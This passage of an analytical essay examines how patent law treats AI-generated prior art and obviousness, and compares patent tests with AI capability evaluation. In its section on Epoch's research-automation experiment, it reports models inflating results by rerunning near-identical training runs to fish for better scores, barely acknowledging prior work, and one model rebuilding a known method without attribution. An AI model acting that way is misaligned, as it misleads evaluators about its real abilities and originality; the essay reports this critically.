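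The main filter is public accessibility. A document counts only if interested people of ordinary skill could find it with reasonable diligence. Yordy and Villasenor discuss several decisions that show how courts apply this:

| Case | Document | Accessible? |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Hall* (1986) | A thesis in one German library, listed in a special catalogue of dissertations | Yes |
| *In re Cronyn* (1989) | Student theses indexed by author's name | No |
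| *Voter Verified* (2012) | An article on a website well known to people working on electronic voting, with no proof that search engines had indexed it | Yes |
| *Blue Calypso* (2016) | A graduate student's report on a university web page, with no proof that a search would have found it | No |

Reben's texts are on the open web, and Yordy reads *In re Lister* as holding that keyword searching can be enough to make a text accessible. He still thinks a court would probably find Reben's texts inaccessible, because the few useful ones are scattered among nonsense and the project does not sort them by subject. He is not confident about this, since courts seldom consider how much work a search would take. In one case, for example, the prior art included cancelled drawings that people could see only by going to the Canadian patent office and asking for the right file.

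### Does the text have to work?

A document that shows the whole invention defeats novelty only if a skilled person could make the invention from it. Examiners presume that this is possible. According to Crouch, the presumption first covered the claims of issued patents, which an examiner had checked. The Federal Circuit extended it to the rest of an issued patent in 2003 and to all publications in *In re Antor Media* (2012). If a conference paper sketches a gearbox without giving gear ratios or materials, the applicant now has to show that a skilled engineer could not build it from the paper. Crouch doubts that the presumption makes sense for bulk AI text, because it rests on the assumption that an author meant to disclose something that works.

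The presumption may be easier to overcome than it sounds. In *In re Morsa* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that applicants don't need to submit sworn statements to challenge a document. The Intellectual Property Owners Association takes this to mean that an applicant can challenge a plainly inadequate text without evidence, and wanted the USPTO to teach examiners this. Loeb & Loeb's *Will AI-Generated Prior Art Ruin the Patent System?* considers removing the presumption for AI-generated text instead. Examiners and applicants would then have to argue about whether a machine wrote a document, which would require a legal rule on who must prove it.

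Even without the presumption, prior art has to teach much less than a patent does. Yordy explains that a patent must teach readers to make and use everything it claims, but an earlier document need only teach them to make one version of the invention.

Suppose that before the battery company filed its patent application, someone had published 5,000 sentences, each describing the company's battery with a different known additive. Chemists know how to mix an additive into an electrolyte, so each sentence would be enough for them to make the battery it described. If people could find the sentences, the one naming additive X could defeat a claim to a battery containing X, even though it would give chemists no hint that X worked.

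A text can also become more likely to block patents as it ages. Yordy notes that readers' own knowledge can fill gaps in a document, and that examiners assess this knowledge as of the later application's filing date. A vague AI-generated description from 2016 might therefore have taught too little to block an application at the time, but enough to block one filed in 2026 if ordinary engineers can now use AI to work out the missing details.

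### Why a thin text can still support obviousness

Most AI-generated texts will lack some element of a later patent claim or teach too little about how to make the invention. They can still support a finding of obviousness, because an examiner can combine several documents. The USPTO's 2024 request for comments quotes a Federal Circuit decision under which a document about a device that doesn't work is still "prior art for all that it teaches". Yordy adds that the combined documents must teach a skilled person to make the invention, but no single one has to.

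Suppose a website had published the phrase "an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot" before the pedal patent in *KSR*. The phrase does not explain how to attach or wire the sensor, but Asano's patent and a sensor catalogue might supply those details.

The examiner would still need to explain why an engineer would have followed that phrase. A program that prints every combination would also have put the sensor on the footpad, the engine and the steering wheel, so its output gives nobody a reason to prefer the pivot. In *KSR*, the market and earlier patents supplied that reason without any machine-generated text. Bulk text is therefore most likely to affect obviousness when it is the only document containing a detail that engineers had an independent reason to want. The Intellectual Property Owners Association similarly wanted examiners to consider whether a skilled person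 would have been motivated to use such a text.

False results could do more harm than random combinations. *Are Fake Papers Prior Art?*, a post by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, discusses a study of apparently AI-fabricated papers on Google Scholar. Researchers search there, so these papers are much easier to find than Reben's texts. The post warns that the USPTO's manual does not seem to let an applicant overcome a document by attacking its source or validity. A fabricated paper reporting that additive X doubled a battery's life might give a chemist both a reason to try X and an expectation that it would work, although nobody had tested it. Trying to prove that the paper was fake and that skilled chemists would not have believed it could be expensive for the applicant.

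### Villasenor's case against unread text

Villasenor argues that massive databases of AI-generated descriptions should not count as printed publications. He first relies on the existing accessibility test. If finding an entry requires an extremely specific query that a skilled person wouldn't know to write, the database is like the theses in *Cronyn*, which were catalogued but not in a useful way. The database also differs from a prominent forum like the website in *Voter Verified*, because people read such forums for the relevance and quality of what others publish there.

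He argues more broadly that the skilled person's knowledge depends on what people know. He writes that it is unreasonable to presume knowledge of supposed art when there is no evidence that "any human has understood its significance". He would therefore require some substantive connection between a text and human understanding. Villasenor (2023) had taken this position in testimony to the US Senate.

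The thesis in *Hall* counted as prior art whether or not anyone had read it, but Villasenor's distinction is still coherent because the thesis's author, at least, understood it. The distinction is harder to apply when an engineer asks a model for fifty designs, skims them and posts them all. *Attention Is All You Need*, a blog post by Solve Intelligence, which sells AI tools for patent work, proposes asking whether a publication has received enough human attention, regardless of who or what wrote it. That test would avoid arguments about authorship, but it could exclude a good thesis that nobody has opened.

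Villasenor also worries that companies could use AI-generated text to get patents for themselves. US law gives inventors a year after their own public disclosure to apply for a patent. A company could train a model on a field's literature, publish an enormous database of its output and then use AI to search it for promising entries. It could apply for patents on those entries within the year, hoping that the database would block everyone else's applications. The company would be claiming to have invented things that nobody there had noticed until after publication. The strategy works only if the database counts as prior art, which is one of Villasenor's reasons for excluding it. The company would also lose the chance to patent those entries in countries without a similar grace period.

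He acknowledges several counterarguments. The *Blue Calypso* court noted the lack of evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the report, so a publisher could argue that one successful query is enough, however obscure, and could even publish a list of queries that find each entry. The publisher could also argue that the databases will become well known, so the usual presumption about the skilled person's knowledge should cover them.

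The Intellectual Property Owners Association thinks existing law is adequate if examiners get better guidance. It argues that diligent people would not expect to find anything relevant among millions of unchecked texts, and doubts that diligence includes searching places known to be unreliable. The association therefore agrees with Villasenor about most of Reben's output. They are more likely to disagree about a clear, correct and easily found description that a machine wrote and nobody has read. The association's approach could let it count as prior art, while Villasenor's requirement of human understanding would exclude it if it came from a database like Reben's. Yordy is less confident in the existing filters and would also require proof that a person or an AI system had recognised the idea as an invention.

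### Better text and better search

The argument that nobody would look through mostly nonsensical text weakens as models improve. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Generate High-quality Patent Claims?* that models could write good first claims from a description of an invention, but did much worse on the claims that depended on them. Even the best model's work needed thorough revision. More recently, in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents.

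Drafting a patent for an existing invention is easier than inventing something, so this does not show that bulk text now describes working inventions. But a company could use a good model to publish a few thousand careful variations on a rival's product. Hattenbach and Glucoft thought a focused, high-quality set like this would be easier to justify as prior art than millions of mostly useless texts. The set would also pass the accessibility test more easily than anything Reben has published.

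Better search has a similar effect. Villasenor acknowledges in a footnote that an entry that now takes a highly specific query to find may later turn up in response to a much vaguer one. Crouch adds that other AI systems can read text that no human will. They can also help people understand it. Ikoma and Mitamura had models compare patent claims with earlier documents, and judged the generative models' explanations accurate enough to show how the two were related. An engineer could therefore find an obscure entry and get an explanation of why it matters. Villasenor's comparison with *Cronyn* would then no longer support his position, which would depend on the requirement of human understanding.

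A text posted in 2016 that could be found only with the search tools of 2026 should still not count against an application filed in 2020. An examiner also has an advantage over people in the field, because pasting the finished claim into a search tool may turn up a match that no reasonable query would have found before the filing date.

A company that uses the same tools to search before filing may find a machine-generated description of its invention and narrow its claims to avoid it, or decide not to apply. But if AI-generated text multiplies faster than search tools improve, useful documents could become harder to find. The USPTO asked in 2024 whether there could be so much of it that a diligent person would no longer find the relevant prior art. If so, documents that people wrote might also fail the accessibility test, and some patents would become easier to get.

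## Can the test tell new AI capability from routine interpolation?

A system that solves a problem on which experts had been stuck for decades may have shown an ability to invent, while a program that prints every combination of known parts has not shown much. People who evaluate AI systems need to tell these cases apart, and judges were separating real inventions from routine combinations long before AI. The obviousness test that judges use is only partly useful to evaluators, because it applies to the result and evaluators want to learn about the system that produced it.

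### What examiners and evaluators both need

Both jobs involve comparing something with what people could already do.

| | Patent examiner | Capability evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The prior art and the skilled person's abilities | Existing methods and the tools researchers already use |
| Cut-off date | The filing date | The end of the system's training data |
| Risk of hindsight | The invention looks easy once the examiner has read it | An evaluator who knows the answer may hint at it in the task |
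| Expected success | Would a skilled person have expected the change to work? | How well would the existing tools have done? |

The cut-off dates work differently in patent law and AI evaluation. Patent law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, so whether the applicant had read a particular document doesn't matter. An evaluator does have to find out whether the system had seen the document, because a system that works out a known result without having seen it has shown real ability, even though nobody could patent the result.

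Judging patentability differs from judging AI capability mainly in how much it matters how someone reached the result. Section 103 bars an examiner from rejecting a claim because of how the invention was made, so a valve gets the same treatment whether an engineer sketched it or a model proposed it. Someone evaluating the model, however, mainly needs to know how the result was reached. If an engineer had already narrowed the choice to three valves and the model picked one, the valve may deserve a patent, but it is very little evidence of new AI capability.

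METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has tried measuring a system's contribution directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives AI models extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

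The older model served as the ordinary tool, so the comparison shows what the newer one added, at least on this task. An examiner who looked only at the finished programs would not learn this, because obviousness depends on the techniques in a program, not on how long it took to write. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly, because the newer model soon becomes the ordinary tool. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

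The same fact can count in opposite directions. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released its own proof later that day. In patent law, near-simultaneous invention suggests that ordinary skill was enough. For someone evaluating AI capability, the second proof makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. Neither inference is very strong here, because two leading AI companies are not ordinary practitioners, and a company can hold back a result until a rival publishes.

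### What does "interpolation" mean?

Sceptics often say that AI systems only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have seen. Interpolation has an exact definition in geometry, but that definition is of little help here.

Each training example can be represented as a point with one coordinate for every number that describes it, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates. The convex hull of the training set contains every weighted average of those points, with no negative weights and weights that add up to one. The hull of two points is the straight line between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. A model interpolates when a new example falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

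By this definition, modern AI systems hardly ever interpolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* earlier points, and almost certainly outside it if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

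They found much the same with real images. A trained network represented each image by 512 numbers, and they kept only 30 of them. Even then, only 14% of new handwritten digits fell inside the hull, as did at most 1% of new images from two collections of photographs. They concluded that extrapolating is not a sign of poor performance, since such networks classify images well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had measured in the wrong space. If the training examples lie along a curve, a new example halfway along it is between its neighbours in the everyday sense but not on the straight line that joins them. The paper compressed the last layer of several image classifiers from 128 numbers to eight or fewer without losing accuracy, and most new images then fell inside the hull.

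Balestriero and colleagues had already warned against drawing conclusions from compressed data. They showed that common compression methods make some corners of a many-dimensional cube appear to lie inside the hull of the others, though none do. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check only partly answers this warning. It shows that the compressed data kept what the classifier needed, but the compressed space may still be the wrong one for deciding what counts as "between".

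Neither paper found the convex hull a good guide to whether a system will get an answer right. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples was a better guide. But both papers studied image classifiers. There is no agreed set of coordinates for a proof or a battery, so no measurement would settle whether a system that designs batteries "only interpolates".

In a looser and more practical sense, routine interpolation can mean getting a result by applying known methods within the range of known examples. This still differs from obviousness, which depends on what people had reason to try and expected to work, not on how far the result is from known examples. The battery in *Adams* used known materials but was not obvious, while a random design may be useless even if it is unlike anything known.

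### Rediscovering a human invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran an experiment that resembles an obviousness test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch started with a technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

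On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that violated the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5's notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Running a model ten thousand times and showing a court only the best answer would be misleading in the same way. The write-ups described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Patent applicants have a similar incentive to play down earlier work, which is one reason examiners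 do their own search. An evaluator who relies on a system's account of its own originality doesn't have the protection of an independent search.

Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Epoch attributed the score mostly to memorisation. An examiner would also refuse to treat the method as new, because the paper became prior art once it was public, whatever a model had been trained on.

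The newer models still did not fully match SDPO, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because a model that falls short with the instructions in front of it would probably also fall short if it had thought of the idea itself. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the idea or that it could not make the idea work. Patent law separates conceiving an invention from carrying it out, and an evaluator could do the same, for example by asking experts to judge a system's proposals before it runs any experiments.

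If two strong models with plenty of computing power could not find SDPO in the experiment, the technique was probably not obvious to a researcher who relied on those models. This is only modest evidence, for the reason already given about weak models and the pedal in *KSR*. A model that failed to find one technique might also still have found another.

The AI company Prime Intellect gave models a more open research task, also without internet access, and reported that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the successful ingredients resembled ones in the literature. Nearly all human inventions also consist of known things, so this is a fairly mild criticism of the models' work. The criticism would be stronger if the literature had also given the models a clear reason to combine those ingredients.

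### A new construction and a longer search

Mathematics is a cleaner comparison because computers can check proofs. Nobody can patent a theorem as such, but one can still ask whether a capable mathematician would have been expected to find it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than standard methods guarantee is as hard as a large class of problems that no known method solves efficiently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In text messages giving her first impressions, which her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing out a solution that lets a checker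 test it by reading only a few symbols. The new code is different from the "long code" and the "short code", two of several that experts already had.

This looks like a strong case for nonobviousness. The problem was well known, able people had failed to solve it, and they had not been considering this construction. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. If the literature discouraged that approach, the proof resembles the *Adams* battery in that respect.

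The computer check shows that the proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are new. Aaronson wrote at the time that apparently no human had yet understood it, so specialists may later trace the strange code to something familiar. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a code that experts already found promising. If so, the theorem was easier to reach than the AI's proof suggests.

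Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. Their progress makes it harder to say how long the field would have remained stuck without AI, although their result was not the full proof.

The records for elliptic curves are a different kind of achievement. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that the next record, 29, took another 18 years. In August 2026, a mathematician and an engineer announced curves of rank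 at least 30 and then 31, and the record is now 32. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the old record in days.

All of these curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. The mathematician Andrej Dujella called AI "a real participant in the search" but pointed out that a human had built the geometric object behind it. Another mathematician, Lewis Combes, had half-expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that somebody had a general method for reaching ever higher ranks, but no such run of records followed.

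This fits the description of routine interpolation fairly well, but the obviousness test might still not treat the new curves as obvious. Searchers have examined about 10<sup>19</sup> curves and found three of rank at least 32. The method was known, but nobody could have predicted that any particular curve would succeed. Battery additive X raised the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. If a court required an expectation that the specific candidate would work, a record curve would count as nonobvious because it was rare, not because anyone had a new idea.

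An evaluator would be wrong to dismiss the records, though, because breaking in days a record that had taken 18 years is a practical gain, even with an old method. How much of that gain came from AI depends on how far the same people could have got with ordinary software and the same computing power. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the AI-assisted search, has also extended the method by finding several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's. That is more than repeating an old search, although the credit may belong mostly to Li rather than to AI.

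Many results fall between these two cases. In Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes models as good at "combining existing things and combining them very well". The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks they are most useful for exploring a thousand dead ends to find a connection that people missed. A sensible test for such a connection, drawn from *KSR*, is whether an expert would have had a reason to make it. If so, the AI mostly saved time; otherwise, the combination is better evidence of something new.

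### GNoME, A-Lab and what counts as new

Materials science had an early dispute over these questions. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million stable crystal structures. That same month, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, where robots followed computer predictions to make powders, and reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts.

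Critics disputed both claims. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's crystals were at once new, credible and useful (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026)). They argued that many were trivial variants of known compounds or implausible mixtures of many elements.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the main critique of A-Lab, and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The predictions were for ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a real sample, two elements may share positions at random, and the resulting disordered compound is often already known. According to the critique, about two thirds of the compounds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and other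 researchers had already reported most of the rest.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis, according to Chemistry World. In January 2026 the journal published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

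Showing that a compound is "new to the platform" doesn't help a patent applicant if anyone has already published it, because the published compound is prior art. It is a reasonable standard for an evaluator, and Epoch used a similar one when it asked for a technique that the models had not seen. The original A-Lab article mistakenly presented evidence that compounds were new to the platform as if it showed that they were new to the world. Even the weaker claim depends on keeping the answers out of the training data and on what counts as success. The corrected figures still include some partly disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

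A later study shows why distance from known examples is a poor measure of achievement. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) sorted about 167,500 experimentally known crystal entries into families by similarity. When they based the families on structures known by 2010, 61% of the structures reported later belonged to one of them. The figure was 36% for a public sample of GNoME's predictions and almost the same for theoretical compounds from an older database of physics calculations.

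By this measure, GNoME went further beyond what was known than laboratory chemists did. But the chemists had made their compounds, whereas GNoME's were predictions. The similar figure for the older database suggests that reaching this distance was not unique to AI. Scoring systems by distance would reward them for proposing things that nobody can make.

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a model to choose the predicted materials that seemed easiest to make, and made 7 of the 16 they tried. But Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that six of those seven had apparently been reported before.

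Di Gianluca and colleagues then tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds met both criteria, ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and many samples separated into several substances. The databases rely heavily on conventional physics calculations, so the experiment tests computer prediction in general more than it tests GNoME.

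The researchers also had trouble establishing what was already known. They had relied mainly on the databases' own labels to screen out known compounds, but a more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three of their targets. One database had labelled as "theoretical" a compound that was already in the standard catalogue of known crystals. A patent examiner who relied on one database would make the same mistake.

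Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that went much better, in which another team worked within a single chemical family and made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted. They suggest this may be because chemists already had good intuitions about that family. If so, the predictions were most reliable where they would have surprised an expert least. Under the obviousness test, such a high success rate can count against an invention, because it shows that people could reasonably have expected it to work. An evaluator can take it as a sign that the tool is dependable, but not necessarily that it is inventive.

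### What does a patent grant show about capability?

Suppose the battery company gets a patent on its battery with additive X and announces that its AI system invented it. An outsider can learn from the grant that an independent examiner searched the prior art and did not establish that the battery was obvious at the filing date. Neither the A-Lab article nor the write-ups from Epoch's models had been through quite that kind of check.

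But the patent was granted for the battery, and we can learn little about the AI from it. Because an AI system cannot be an inventor, the company would undermine its own patent if it meant that the AI did everything alone. Reading the patent probably would not settle how people and the AI divided the work, since Rai found that AI-focused drug companies rarely mention AI in their patents.

The patent may also reflect the company's data more than its model. The company's private model could have ranked X far higher than public models did only because the company had better test results to train on. An ordinary model might have done as well with the same data. An evaluator would have to test this to tell whether the company has a better AI system or just better data, but the patent examiner has no reason to run that test.

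The model may also have been lucky. If it made 50 suggestions and each had an 8% chance of working, about four would work, and the company would patent the best one and leave out the rest. The failures don't affect whether X was obvious, but an evaluator needs to know about them, because a system that succeeds 4 times in 50 is much less capable than one that succeeds 40 times.

A patent does not prove that the invention works well. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* distinguishes between computing a material, making it and confirming its identity. Because a patent can rest partly on prophetic examples, it may cover a material that has only been computed.

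A refusal is equally hard to interpret. An AI system could independently work out a compound that a chemist had described in an obscure thesis. The examiner would rightly refuse the patent, but the system would still have shown the ability that Epoch was looking for. A company with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture couldn't patent it either, because mathematical proofs aren't patentable.

Counting patents doesn't solve these problems. If the legal standard lags behind companies' use of AI, as Abbott feared, more routine results will qualify for patents. The number of AI-assisted patents could then rise because more companies had started using AI, even if the systems themselves had stopped improving.

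## How could the standard be changed?

Ni sorts proposals for adapting the obviousness standard to AI into three groups. Status quo proposals keep the present test and rely on the flexibility of existing law, reformist ones redefine the "person" or the "skill", and replacement ones drop the skilled person and rely on other evidence. He finds serious faults in all three. Some of his reasons depend on American statutes and precedents, so they would carry little weight in another country or after Congress changed the law. Others, such as the difficulty of comparing secret AI models, would apply anywhere.

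### Letting ordinary skill rise with the tools

The most modest proposal is to keep the test as it is. A court would determine which AI tools people in the field ordinarily used at the filing date and assume the skilled person had them. Connor Romm, whom Ni quotes, would count accessible tools as part of the prior art and assume the skilled person has "the good sense to use" them. Maurice Schellekens expects that as better AI enters the normal toolkit, "the bar of inventiveness will rise automatically".

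This would address Abbott's fear that average workers will patent their routine output, and would do so field by field. The standard could also fall. Haque and colleagues point out that AI might become less useful or less popular in some fields, for example because of regulation or cost, and the level of skill would then fall too.

Ni's main objection is that nobody has set out steps a court could follow to work out what a skilled person with AI can do. This objection is strong in drug research, where companies keep their best models secret, but weaker in circuit design, where AI comes as part of standard software. Courts have also never had precise steps for determining ordinary skill. In *GPAC*, the Federal Circuit inferred it partly from a reference book on asbestos. But Schellekens is too optimistic in saying "automatically", because someone still has to prove which tools the skilled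 person had.

Europeans have made similar proposals. *The Inventor's New Tool* (2017) argued that inventions made with AI are patentable as long as the average skilled person would not routinely use that AI. Taken literally, this test would deny patents to too many inventions, since people often make nonobvious inventions with routine tools. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Trends and developments in artificial intelligence challenges to patent law* (2021) summarises a study that regards AI systems mainly as tools that people use.

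Carpmaels & Ransford's *AI and inventive step* (2026) describes the distinction between "would" and "could" as still central at the European Patent Office. A European examiner who assumes the skilled person had access to an AI model should therefore ask whether that person would have used it on this problem and whether they would have followed its suggestion.

### Perritt's remedy

Applicants could also adapt without any change in the law. Perritt advises patent lawyers to ask inventors which parts of an invention came from a sudden insight and which from painstaking experiment, and to write the claims around the insights. If the inventor used AI, the lawyer should make sure the claims clearly express the features the AI did not suggest.

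Perritt argues that insights tend to produce inventions that nobody can trace step by step from the prior art. Accepting this argument would not change what a court does. The law no longer requires a flash of genius, and Perritt accepts that an inventor cannot win by testifying that the idea came during a jog. He also concedes that some inventions that come from a flash of insight are obvious, and that some that come from patient experiment are not.

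Given that concession, the insight matters very little. The patent is protected because the prior art offers no path to the invention, and courts already look for such a path. Perritt's own example shows the difficulty of relying on insight. He says a claim in Edison's light-bulb patent, which combined a carbon filament with an all-glass bulb emptied of air, captured the inventor's key insight, yet he also uses Edison as his model of the inventor who tries everything.

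The remedy is sensible drafting advice, because a feature that no document or model suggests makes a claim harder to attack. But each added feature narrows the patent, and a competitor may be able to avoid the patent by leaving that feature out. Whether the remedy could save the patent system depends on Perritt's doubtful premise that AI cannot have insights. He acknowledges that the legal scholar Robin Feldman, who also expects AI to make more inventions obvious, thinks the flash of genius "could mean less and less".

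### Presuming that ordinary AI is uncreative

Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Regina Jin would have courts treat the ordinary AI as an uncreative model that the prior art already discloses. The skilled person could presumably use it to search and calculate, but a court would not assume that it could come up with a new design. This would prevent the mass rejection that Perritt fears.

Ni puts this proposal in his status quo group, although it departs a long way from *KSR*. The Supreme Court gave the skilled person ordinary creativity, and a rule that allows only uncreative tools would take some of it away. Ni argues that restricting people's tools also restricts what they can create, in answer to the possible objection that the human user supplies the creativity.

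The conflict with *KSR* is a problem only in the United States, and Congress could remove it. A more lasting objection is that the presumption would be false in any field where people routinely use models to propose new designs. Companies in those fields could patent whatever their models routinely produced. Courts could let challengers rebut the presumption with evidence about the field, but the presumption would then change little in litigation, where challengers already have to prove obviousness.

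### A team, or the best equipment

Dan Traficonte and Ben Armstrong would replace the skilled person with a team of ordinary skill. A court would decide which specialists an ordinary project includes and what they would find obvious as a team. The proposal suits drug research, where chemists, biologists and machine learning specialists work together, though it was not designed for AI. If AI became capable enough, Traficonte and Armstrong would equip the team with it.

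The change might have mattered in *AliveCor*, where the Board accepted a skilled person without advanced expertise in machine learning. If the Board had instead used a team that included a machine learning engineer, AliveCor could have argued more forcefully that Apple's expert was not qualified to testify from the team's perspective. But such a team would also have found more uses of machine learning obvious, which would have hurt AliveCor.

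Ni thinks a team would make little difference, because courts can already credit one person with knowledge of several fields. He also worries that teams communicate badly and that courts could not measure how much this matters. This second objection is weaker, especially in England, where judges already reason about a skilled team without having to measure how well its members communicate.

Gurgula proposes that the skilled person should have the best available AI, building on the English *Genentech* judgment, in which a "hypothetical team" has the best available equipment. A court would then identify the leading model at the filing date and would not have to work out what an average model could do. Under the judgment, the team must also reach the solution "without exceeding the permitted maximum of inventive thinking", so better equipment would not make the team members themselves more inventive.

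Ni objects that American law requires ordinary skill, which is a good reason for an American court to reject the proposal, but not for an English court or Congress. His practical objections are harder to answer. Models improve so quickly that a judge may struggle to identify the best one from several years earlier, and a judge who has seen later breakthroughs may underestimate how difficult the invention was. There may also be no single best model, since one may better predict whether a molecule binds and another whether it is toxic. Villasenor's objection to relying on scarce tools applies here too.

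Abbott would go further still and eventually replace the skilled person with a machine. *Safeguarding a Human Centric Patent System* classifies this as a "posthumanist reform". Ni considers fully automated inventive machines too distant to plan for, but that judgement looks less secure now that AI has proved long-open conjectures in mathematics.

### Judging the algorithm and the data

Reinbold would replace the ordinary practitioner with a "person having ordinary skill in AI". He adapts his test from *Altana v. Teva* (2009), a Federal Circuit case about chemical compounds. In such cases, a court considers whether a chemist would have chosen a particular known compound as a starting point, had a reason to alter it, and expected to succeed. Reinbold substitutes an algorithm and data for the compound:

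1. Would an ordinary user have chosen the algorithm and data as a starting point?
2. Would the prior art and the data have given that user a reason to alter the algorithm to obtain the invention?
3. Would the user have had a reasonable expectation of success?

He would also have courts consider how much data the user selected, whether it was labelled, and what the user was trying to do. The more control the user had, the more likely the invention would be to pass. He compares this to copyright in a collection of facts, where nobody owns the facts but an original selection of them may be protected. The test is meant to reward people for using AI skilfully without rewarding them for what the machine did, and it excludes inventions that AI conceives by itself.

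Ni replies that patentability depends on the claimed invention, not on how someone made it. He cites the last sentence of section 103, under which the manner of invention shall not *negate* patentability. This is a better argument against part of Reinbold's test than against all of it. A court would breach the provision if it refused a patent because the user had exercised little control. Giving an applicant credit for an unusual choice of data would not breach its wording, although the court would still be considering something other than the invention itself.

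Much depends on whose algorithm and data the court considers. Ni takes Reinbold to mean the applicant's. But in *Altana*, the question was whether a chemist would have selected the challenger's proposed starting compound. If a challenger could likewise propose any algorithm and data ordinary in the field, the test would not depend on how the applicant worked, and most of Ni's objection would no longer apply.

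The second question is also dated, since people who use general-purpose models seldom alter the algorithm.

Haque and colleagues also argue that a model trained on highly specialised, proprietary data may produce results that go beyond the obvious output of common models, much as a talented inventor goes beyond an ordinary worker. Ni treats this as a new kind of objective indicia and includes it among the replacement proposals. That is a little misleading, because Haque and colleagues mainly argue that ordinary skill should rise as AI becomes ubiquitous, which belongs in Ni's status quo group.

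His first objection to counting such data is that it would fail the nexus requirement, because the quality of a training set concerns the preparation for the invention, not what the patent claims. Another country could drop this requirement, or American courts could relax it, but his second objection would still apply. Large drug companies hold most of the valuable data, so counting it would make it easier for companies that already have an advantage to get patents, and would discourage them from sharing what they know.

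A company that used expensive private data to develop a product may have taken an unusual route to something everyone else could have reached with ordinary tools. Its use of that data therefore doesn't prove that the product was hard to find.

### Rewarding the discovery of a problem

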